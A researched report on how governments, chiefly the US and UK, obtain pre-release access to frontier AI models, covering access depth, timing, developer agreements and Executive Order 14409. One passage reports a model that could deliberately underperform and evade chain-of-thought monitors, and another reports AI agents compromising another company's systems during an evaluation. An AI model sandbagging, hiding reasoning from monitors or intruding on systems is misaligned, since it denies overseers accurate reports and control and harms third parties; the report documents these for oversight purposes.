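# Government access to frontier AI models: who gets which developer's models, when, and what follows for national security

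## What does government access to a frontier AI model consist of?

Government access to frontier AI models covers the arrangements under which officials test or use the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The companies that develop these models decide who may use them and keep most of the strongest ones on servers they control, so what a government knows about a new model depends largely on its developer. This can make access uneven. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, as of early September 2026 British government testers had examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release but had not received Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, although similar organisations in the United States had.

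The British testers work for the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart is a small centre in the Commerce Department, formerly called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which matches President Trump's instruction to federal agencies to drop the words "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to figures in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

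Other US bodies matter as much. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Defense Department's signals-intelligence agency. Breaking Defense (2026) described it as central to the newest access arrangements because it defines the "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, directs the defence of civilian federal networks. The Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates cyber policy from the White House. The Commerce Secretary also invited the office's head, Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the testing centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information.

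### Purposes

Officials want these models for three reasons, and each calls for a somewhat different version of the model.

Evaluation access lets officials find out what a model can do. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models not yet released, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An evaluator needs access to the model's full capabilities and a secure place to run it, and can return the model when the tests end.

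Operational access lets an agency use the model in its own work. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, directs the national security agencies to work with industry so that their staff can use the most advanced models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An analyst needs a product that stays stable for years on the network where the agency keeps its data, and has little use for a half-trained version. Testers need a different version, so neither a testing agreement nor a purchase contract by itself provides both kinds of access.

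The remaining purpose is to give defenders a head start. A model that can find unknown flaws in software can help attackers as well as the software's maintainers, so the maintainers gain if they have it first. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that while the company was testing Astra on flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, the model discovered and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which OpenAI began reporting to the maintainers. Anthropic had already acted on this reasoning in April 2026, when it kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive work.

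The government acts partly as a recipient of access and partly as a broker, since most cyber defenders are outside government. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), anticipates that developers and officials will jointly choose "trusted partners" to receive covered frontier models early. It also directs CISA to help state and local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including these models where appropriate.

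The purposes of access overlap in practice. The same order asks developers to give the federal government access to a model for up to 30 days before the trusted partners get it, but does not say what officials may do with the model in that time. The Congressional Research Service interprets this period as time to probe models for both offensive and defensive cyber applications, which is broader than safety testing.

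### Depth

Depth is how much of the model, and how much information about it, the developer opens to the outsider. The usual terms come from software testing. With *black-box* access, a tester sees only inputs and outputs; *grey-box* access adds some of the inner workings, and *white-box* access adds all of them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) applied these terms to AI and added "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built and deployed the system. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) broke the categories down into specific methods, and most of the steps below follow its account.

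The shallowest form of access is querying the model through the same interface customers use, which shows a tester what a member of the public could get from it. If the model refuses to write an attack program, the tester cannot easily tell whether it could have written one. Limits on the number of queries may also leave too few results for sound statistics.

A safeguards-off version removes much of that doubt. Developers train a model to refuse some requests, and they add classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. A "helpful-only" model has not been trained to refuse, and a developer can switch off the classifiers for a particular tester. The tester then measures something close to what the model can do. NIST says that developers frequently supply CAISI with models of this kind. UK AISI ran its latest cyber tests of Astra with the cyber safeguards disabled,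 and warned in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not describe the publicly available model.

OpenAI's own figures show how far the two versions can diverge. In the company's tests with jailbreaks, prompts that try to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Astra is also much better than Sol at finding and exploiting flaws. A government that had only the ordinary versions could therefore conclude that the stronger model was the less dangerous one. That might be right about what a member of the public can do with Astra now, but it would be badly wrong about what the model could do for someone who stole it or found a reliable way past the refusals.

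Access can also include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Developers often show customers only a summary of this text, or nothing. With the raw text, a tester can see whether a failed task was beyond the model or the model held back, and whether it had noticed that it was being tested. This evidence has become weaker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, states that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection. The model was acting under instruction in those tests, and OpenAI had not seen hidden messages in the reasoning text, but testers in late 2026 have less reason to trust a clean chain of thought than they had a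 year earlier.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on data the tester chooses, brings out abilities that prompts miss even when the model's safeguards are off. Training on examples of successful attacks, for instance, gives a firmer upper bound on the model's abilities and comes closer to what a well-funded adversary could train it to do. Fine-tuning is especially valuable when outsiders can also modify the model, as they can with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

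At about this depth of access, a developer may also reveal the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. A tester can use these probabilities to calculate directly the chance that the model produces an exact dangerous answer. If that chance is one in a thousand, a tester who can only sample needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once, since 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times is about 0.05.

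Developer documents and staff can provide information that testing cannot. Charnock and colleagues sort this information into training data, deployment settings, the developer's own test results, and safeguards. Testers can use it to decide where to look, for instance if the training data contained much material on a dual-use subject, and to check whether the company's private findings agree with outside ones. Developers often give an assurance instead of the documents. For example, OpenAI gave a statement to METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Access to information is largely separate from the level of access to the model, since a developer can answer every question about a model that it only lets outsiders query.

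The last kind of access is to the weights, the numbers that are set during training and make up the model. A tester with full access to them can watch and change the model's internal activity as it works, and search for signs of deception that do not appear in its output. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which such methods uncovered dangerous capabilities that questioning had missed. A government that also holds a copy of the weights on its own machines can run tests that the developer does not observe. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) lists an intermediate arrangement, "de facto white-box" access, in which the tester can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy the weights. NIST's announcement mentions testing in classified environments but not who holds the weights there.

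Researchers draw the boundaries between these levels differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* counts the ability to fine-tune as white-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access and reserve white-box for testers who can also change the rule that training uses to adjust the model. They based their ranking on published evaluation reports, earlier research and conversations with experts. They did not run a trial in which teams with different levels of access tested the same model, so how much each level adds is uncertain.

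Developers have reasons not to grant the deepest level of access. Even word probabilities can help an outsider reconstruct details of a model's size and design, and malicious users could use a helpful-only version to carry out attacks. Charnock and colleagues think that temporary accounts, activity logs and work on the developer's premises can contain most of this risk. The Congressional Research Service also raises the concern that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems would attract attackers.

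### Timing

Access can begin at five points in a model's life. Earlier access leaves more time to act on a finding, but the model may still change before anyone outside the company uses it.

The earliest access is during training, when developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions such "snapshots" and says that external evaluators test different iterations of the model. A government with checkpoints could anticipate a capability before the developer had decided on a release. But later checkpoints can be more capable, so a reassuring result may not hold for the finished model.

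The next stage is internal deployment, when the company's own staff use the model. OpenAI at first restricted internal use of Astra, and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it more widely as a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software by itself. A model can already cause harm at this stage, which a government cannot observe if its access starts at release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI says Astra was not involved, but it treats unauthorised action by a model as a danger during internal development as well as after release.

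"Pre-release testing" can refer to either of the next two points, before release to selected partners or before release to the public. The two releases can be months apart, and the public release may never happen. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only to vetted people and organisations, so for that model the question is whether officials get it before those partners do. The 30-day period in Executive Order 14409 ends with the release to partners. Different functions of one model can also have different release dates. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first, then widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

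After release, officials can test the same model the public uses. This is too late to influence the launch, but it is the only time they can examine the safeguards as the public encounters them. NIST's agreements also cover testing after release. When a developer with no agreement releases an open-weight model, officials get their first chance to test it and immediate access to the weights.

### Equal and sequenced access

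Access is equal when a government receives every leading developer's models at the same stage, to the same depth and on the same terms. The terms include who may see the model, what officials may use it for and whether they may publish what they find. Access is sequenced when it comes at different times or depths, whether by design or by accident.

A government may have an early version of one company's model but only the public product from another. Within a government, an intelligence service may have a model that a civilian department lacks. The Federal Register text of Executive Order 14409 refers to access for "the Federal Government" without specifying which offices will have it. CAISI's agreements widen access somewhat, because evaluators from other agencies may take part in the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials from across government that the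 centre convenes. The US government may also see a model before an ally does. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed a report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked for this sequence in September. In October, Britain's AI minister said that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

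The date a government received a model can mislead on its own, because versions released together can have different safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 with identical weights. Fable 5.1, for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them for approved users. (Anthropic describes the Mythos safeguards as "more permissive" in the summary of the system card, but says in a later section that Mythos has none.) If Anthropic had given Fable 5.1 to one government and Mythos 5.1 to another that day, both would have had the same underlying model, but their testers could have written very different reports on whether it helps to build a biological weapon, and a third government with the helpful-only version might have reported something different again.

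## Which developers give the US government their models before release, and on what terms?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreements that let the US Commerce Department's testing centre examine their models before release. The agreements are voluntary, and outsiders know them only from short official announcements and press reports. Meta has no known agreement, though it said in June 2026 that it hoped to sign one soon.

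### From two agreements to five

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign agreements with the centre, on 29 August 2024. It was then called the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had created after its 2023 executive order on AI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed its own memorandum of understanding, which gave the institute access to "major new models" before and after their public release. The parties also planned joint research on how to measure dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that such memoranda are not legally binding. A company could therefore go back on its commitment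 to supply models without breaking the law.

The arrangement continued after the change of administration. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". The new name left out "safety", but FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that the centre's main role was largely unchanged and still included voluntary agreements with companies.

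On 5 May 2026 NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The trade publication MeriTalk identified those partnerships as the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March. Anthropic's agreement with the centre therefore seems to have survived the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

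NIST did not disclose what the renegotiation changed or when it took place. In its 2024 announcement, NIST emphasized safety research and ways to reduce risk, but by 2026 it was emphasizing national security and the government's need to understand AI capabilities and the state of international competition. The 2026 announcement does not mention the British institute, which was a named partner in 2024.

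Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the Commerce Department took the details of the three new agreements off its website in May, the same month it announced them, without explanation. White House officials had told the centre to remove the details until Executive Order 14409 was finished, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The agreements themselves appear to have stayed in force. In late June, Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* still listed Google, Microsoft and xAI among the companies that had agreed to give the centre early access.

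The centre became CAISSI in the autumn. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) shows that NIST had changed the title of its general AI page by 30 September, and Reuters was using the centre's new name by 12 October. The official page still lists voluntary agreements and model evaluations among the centre's duties.

### Published and unpublished terms

NIST has published only an outline of the terms. They cover testing before and after release, "frequently" on versions with reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators from several agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and testing can take place in classified settings. NIST also wrote that it kept the drafting flexible so that the work could keep pace with the technology.

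NIST has not named a body to lead the classified tests. Its *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* puts the centre in charge of unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. For other work, the centre is to coordinate with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies, so one of those bodies may lead the classified tests.

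Many details that would show how useful the access is are unpublished. NIST has not said how long before release any developer provides its models, so the lead time could be two months or two days. The word "frequently" implies that some models arrive with their safeguards on, but not which developers send them. NIST has not mentioned fine-tuning, the raw chain of thought or the weights, so testers may only be able to query a helpful-only model, or they may have much more access. It is also unclear who decides which new models count as "major".

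The announcements also don't require developers to delay a release until testing ends, or to fix any problems the tests find. NIST refers only to "voluntary product improvements". A developer could apparently release a model while the centre was still testing it without breaking the published terms.

Whether the five agreements have the same terms is also unknown. OpenAI and Anthropic began with separate memoranda, and the other three companies signed nearly two years later, under a different administration. NIST describes all five agreements in the same general language, which would fit either a standard contract or five separately negotiated ones. The total of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 does not show whether the terms match, because NIST has not broken it down by developer or stage. The evaluations could have been split evenly among the five companies, or the centre could have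 spent nearly all its time on OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and the makers of open-weight models

In June 2026 Engadget, citing the New York Times, reported that Meta was the only major developer that had not voluntarily submitted its models, and that officials had been emailing the company to request them. Meta's spokesman said it was "working through the details". Herald Business, a South Korean outlet, quoted a Commerce Department spokesman who called such agreements standard practice for the centre. The White House later invited Meta to a 4 August meeting about voluntary cyber tests, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). By early December, no report had emerged that Meta had signed a testing agreement.

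Meta has kept releasing models in the meantime, including Muse Spark Open in mid-October (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*). If the model's weights are published, as its name implies, the centre could have started testing it that day without Meta's help. It is not publicly known whether officials saw it earlier.

Amazon and Nvidia do not appear in either of NIST's announcements. The New York Times evidently did not count them when it called Meta the only holdout, perhaps because it meant only the companies with the best-known models.

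Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, which now houses xAI's Grok models, have signed the White House accord of September 2026. Amazon and Microsoft were not among the signatories that met officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord works differently from the testing agreements. Its signatories promised to hire an external auditor and form an internal monitoring team by the end of 2026, and to aim for a first review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. The White House did not mention any duty to give officials a model. Meta, which attended the meeting, has no known testing agreement, but Microsoft has one.

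The centre does not need permission to test an open-weight model. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April 2026, and later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June. Its duties include looking for backdoors and covert foreign influence in such systems. Officials get no advance notice this way, but once they have the weights, they can study the model for as long as they like and retrain it. They may therefore be able to study a Chinese model more closely than an American one whose developer allows only queries.

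The table summarizes these facts. "Common terms" are the ones NIST published in May 2026, and "no source" means that neither NIST nor the press reports cited in this section cover the point. The table leaves out lead time and full depth of access, which would be "no source" for all five signatories.

| Developer | Date of agreement | Known terms | Known tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 29 August 2024; renegotiated by May 2026 | Common terms; the 2024 text specified "major new models" | Engadget reported work on unreleased models by June 2026; names of models: no source |
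| Anthropic | 29 August 2024; renegotiated by May 2026 | Common terms; the 2024 text specified "major new models" | Engadget reported work on unreleased models by June 2026. US testers had Mythos 5.1 by early September; whether before its release: no source |
| Google DeepMind | 5 May 2026 | Common terms | Herald Business reported that it had submitted its latest model by late June 2026; whether before release: no source |
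| Microsoft | 5 May 2026 | Common terms | As for Google DeepMind |
| xAI | 5 May 2026 | Common terms | As for Google DeepMind |
| Meta | None known; "hope to sign" in June 2026 | No source | No source |
| Amazon | No source | No source | No source |
| Nvidia | No source for a testing agreement; signed the White House accord | No source | No source |
| DeepSeek and Z.ai (open-weight) | No source; the centre can download the models | No source | No source; NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2 after its release |

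### Money, staff and leadership

The centre received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The number of developers with agreements rose from two to five over that time. Funding per developer therefore fell from $5 million in 2024 to $2 million now, and that money also pays for the centre's other work.

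The centre also helps to write security guidelines, assesses foreign models, represents the United States abroad in discussions of AI regulation and standards, and helps the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, evaluate AI products that agencies buy. A slide deck by NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre, including the spread of AI through the US economy and the adoption of American AI overseas. The list did not include pre-release testing by name, although "secure deployment" could cover it.

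Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the centre's funding at one-eighth of the British institute's, but Transformer reported in July that the British institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. A loan probably explains most of the difference between the two funding ratios. Transformer counts about $15 million for the centre for the year, including part of the $10 million that the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal IT projects, lent it over two years. Without the loan, the centre's funding for the year would be about $10 million. Eight times that is $80 million, which is a little over five times $15 million.

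People who can test frontier models can earn far more at the companies that build them, so more money would not solve the centre's staffing problem at once. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, raised this difficulty at a House hearing in July. He wanted the centre to be able to recruit experts for "tours of duty", and agreed that it needed more resources. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, which the House science committee advanced unanimously in June, would write the centre into law and provide $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks the need is closer to $100 million. He proposed that sum in an amendment, but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would require.

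The centre has also lacked steady leadership. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director.

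### The halt to public reports

In June 2026, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented Executive Order 14409. The centre continued testing models and advising agencies internally, according to the Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. Congress began to ask about the missing reports in August. In November, the Associated Press still reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

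The halt was not complete. The centre's official page links to its assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released after officials ordered the halt. NIST has also announced guidance from the centre, under its new name, on how developers should prepare for incidents during training and evaluation. Neither exception concerns American developers' frontier models, which the five agreements cover.

The missing reports make the centre's work hard to judge. Transformer pointed out that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none from the American centre. The British institute may have tested more thoroughly, or the American centre may have reported problems privately, so the documents are weak evidence about the quality of the centre's work.

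### Closer to the White House

The centre is part of the Commerce Department, but two former officials told Associated Press in November that the administration had recently asked its staff to also report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters had described a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department and argued that the centre's leaders should be closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions.

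Some critics who spoke to the Associated Press fear that politics will influence judgements about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that the centre may alter or soften its findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, sees a wider move to treat model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy and executive discretion. He cited the leadership of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump formed in October to coordinate federal work on AI. Its leaders include the Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

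Others told Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. Events in June give this view some support. The government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company shut the models down for everyone to be sure of complying. According to Transformer, the centre appears to have tested the technology days earlier, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do, yet the centre's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision. Senior figures with access to the president made that decision. Testers who report to Kratsios and Cairncross might at least be heard, and Kratsios has already publicly supported a larger budget.

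So far there is more evidence for the critics' concern. The White House removed Burns, had the May announcement taken down and stopped the public reports before any plan to move staff became known, so the centre's formal place in the Commerce Department did not protect it. The hoped-for benefits had not arrived by November, when the centre's allocation was still $10 million and it still had no permanent director. A law that fixed the centre's duties would probably protect its independence better than a reorganisation in either direction.

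### What a small centre can do for equal treatment

Even if all five agreements were identical, the centre would struggle to apply them equally. A thorough evaluation takes specialists in several fields, secure facilities and a lot of computing time, and developers do not schedule their launches around the centre's capacity. The centre therefore has to choose which models to examine closely. It could reasonably start with those that look most dangerous, but it needs to do some testing to identify them.

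Habit and convenience are likely to affect the choice too. Staff have worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and a company's models are easier to evaluate when it sends engineers and ready-made test tools rather than only a login. If these factors do affect the choice, the government will know most about the developers that have cooperated longest or helped most. A short file on another company's model might mean that the model is harmless, or that the centre spent only three days on it. Congress and the public cannot tell which without published results or a breakdown of the 40 evaluations.

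OpenAI wants the centre to have a bigger role, and in August it asked the administration to give the centre's specialists a key part in any cyber testing. But analysts quoted in the Wall Street Journal story warned that developers may worry that security officials will judge a model risky and slow its release. A developer that hands over its strongest model early gives the government more reasons to intervene, while one that has signed no agreement can release first and wait for officials to contact it.

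## How does the 30-day early-access framework under Executive Order 14409 work?

Executive Order 14409 followed from Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of critical infrastructure companies, under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, these companies reportedly used the model to find thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software, so that maintainers could repair them before they became public. Under the order, partners still get access before everyone else, but the federal government gets access before the partners, and officials have a say in choosing them.

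### From 90 days to 30

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank, also traces the order to the Mythos announcement. Around the same time, Google's threat intelligence team reported the first case it had seen of an attacker exploiting an unpublished flaw with a technique that an AI had developed.

Some officials wanted something stronger than a voluntary scheme. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to a commentary in Just Security. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that arguments inside the administration over how restrictive and how mandatory to make the programme delayed the order for weeks.

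The draft was voluntary and gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials pushed for 14 days. Trump planned to sign the draft on 21 May but pulled out hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns that reviews would slow American companies in their competition with China. On 2 June Trump privately signed a version with a 30-day limit.

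The difference between 90 days and 30 is large for developers. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026 and began releasing its successor, GPT-6 Astra, 56 days later, on 3 September. A full 90-day window would have been longer than the gap between the two releases.

Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text otherwise nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. The lobbying firm BGR noticed one other change, which routes NIST's part in the process through the Commerce Secretary. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm, called the shorter window a minor win for the tech industry. In his view, Sacks delayed the order but lost the larger argument, because Trump signed practically the same document.

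### Section 3, step by step

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave three officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the scheme. They are the Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary (whom the order calls the Secretary of War) acting through the director of the NSA, and the Homeland Security Secretary acting through the director of CISA. The three had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary.

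Their first task was to build a classified benchmarking process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order does not define advanced cyber capabilities, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini expects the definition to be developed within the classified process. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may learn that its model is covered without learning which tests it passed.

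The NSA director then makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the CISA director and others in the Defense Department. Read strictly, the order's phrase "such a determination" refers to where the threshold lies, but lawyers and analysts generally take it to include the decision on each model, which would mean that the same official sets the standard and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no qualified outsider could then catch a mistake.

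The remaining steps depend on the developer. While a model is in development, its developer can ask the government whether the model meets the designation. The developer has good reason to ask, since it cannot run a classified test itself. But the order sets no deadline for a reply, and Wilson Sonsini notes that a developer has few ways to challenge an answer it disagrees with.

The developer of a covered model can give the federal government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners. The order makes this access subject to "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, to safeguards against insiders who might leak or misuse the model, and to limits on use and disclosure.

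The developer and the government also work together to select the trusted partners. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A separate part of the order sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. A bank or power company that used early access to a model to find a software flaw could presumably report it there, and the clearinghouse could then help distribute the patch to others that run the same software.

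The closing clause of Section 3 states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. A second article in Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed such a permit without statutory authority, and the order cites none. However, the clause covers only Section 3. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports, which the department used against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

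### When the 30 days run

The order counts the 30-day window back from a model's release to trusted partners, which can come much earlier than the public release. News reports often misdescribe this. DW, for instance, wrote that developers can share models with the government "30 days before their public release".

Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to selected banks and hospitals on 1 October and to the public on 1 December. Under the order, the government's window could open on 1 September. If the 30 days were mistakenly counted back from the public release, the window would open on 1 November, a month after the banks and hospitals had received the model, and officials could hardly help choose those recipients.

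The 30 days are also a maximum, so officials may get less time, and even the full 30 days may not be enough for a thorough evaluation. A developer that hands over its model three days before the partners get it still complies with the order. The end of the window depends on when the developer plans to release the model, and the order has no provision for delaying the release if officials have not finished.

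The order assumes a stage when only partners have the model. If a developer releases a model straight to the public, there is no partner release date to count back from. The framework therefore fits open-weight models badly, because publishing the weights gives everyone the model at once. Their developers could add a private stage first, but they would do so mainly to fit the framework.

### What the order leaves open

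Developers do not have to take part, and the order does not describe what happens if one declines or how officials might then obtain its model. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, points to the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, as one possible route. The Biden administration used the act to make developers report information to the Commerce Department. The firm also considers a covered model a strong candidate for export controls. A developer that asks for a determination might therefore help the government build a case for restricting its model.

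The order does not require every company to provide the same lead time, depth of access or version of its model. One developer could provide a version with the safeguards off for 30 days while another provided a login to its ordinary product for three days, and both would count as participants. The order also does not specify whether the threshold applies to a model with its safeguards on or off. This matters for pairs such as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which differ only in their safeguards.

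There are no published criteria for trusted partners either, so a regional bank that wants early access cannot tell whether it qualifies, and a developer cannot predict which of its preferred partners officials will accept. Wilson Sonsini warns that applicants may have to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration with the government.

The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the framework if it was mediocre at hacking. Officials may still test such a model under the Commerce Department centre's voluntary agreements, which cover biological and chemical risks. General-purpose models tend to improve in many fields together, so a cyber threshold will probably catch most of the strongest ones, but it is much less likely to catch a specialised biology model.

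### The framework of August 2026

The order only outlined the framework, and officials had to write the rest. A White House official told Semafor that they finished by the 1 August deadline. On 3 August the White House announced that the document was final but did not disclose its contents, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start to use it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not identify who had seen the document (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

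Even the largest developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, had not seen the framework's details before a White House briefing on 4 August. Semafor's sources expected it to resemble the evaluations already under way. The administration generally left smaller companies and developers of open-source models out of its conversations, according to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.

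Several groups have since tried to get the document published. On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy (2026) asked a court to order faster processing of its requests for records on the framework and on the clearinghouse, called "GOLD EAGLE" in its motion. It made the requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. The defendants are the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and that department's export-control bureau. The NSA, which makes the main decision under the order, is not a defendant, so even a complete victory might leave out many of the most important records.

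On 9 September more than two dozen organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, sent Trump a letter asking him to release the framework. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. Several senators had also written to the administration asking for information.

According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the framework was still secret on 13 October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House statement that CNA relayed on 3 December set dates for company controls under the separate AI accord, but CNA reported no mention of publishing the framework. The framework therefore appears to have stayed secret for at least four months.

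### GPT-5.6 and Astra

OpenAI released GPT-5.6, whose strongest version is called Sol, in a limited preview on 26 June. That was five weeks before officials finished the framework, although GPT-5.6 is sometimes treated as the first model to pass through it. OpenAI limited the release at the direct request of the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

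Around 20 companies took part at first. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each of them, a stricter condition than OpenAI had expected. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. The order provides for a joint choice, so a government veto over each customer would go beyond it.

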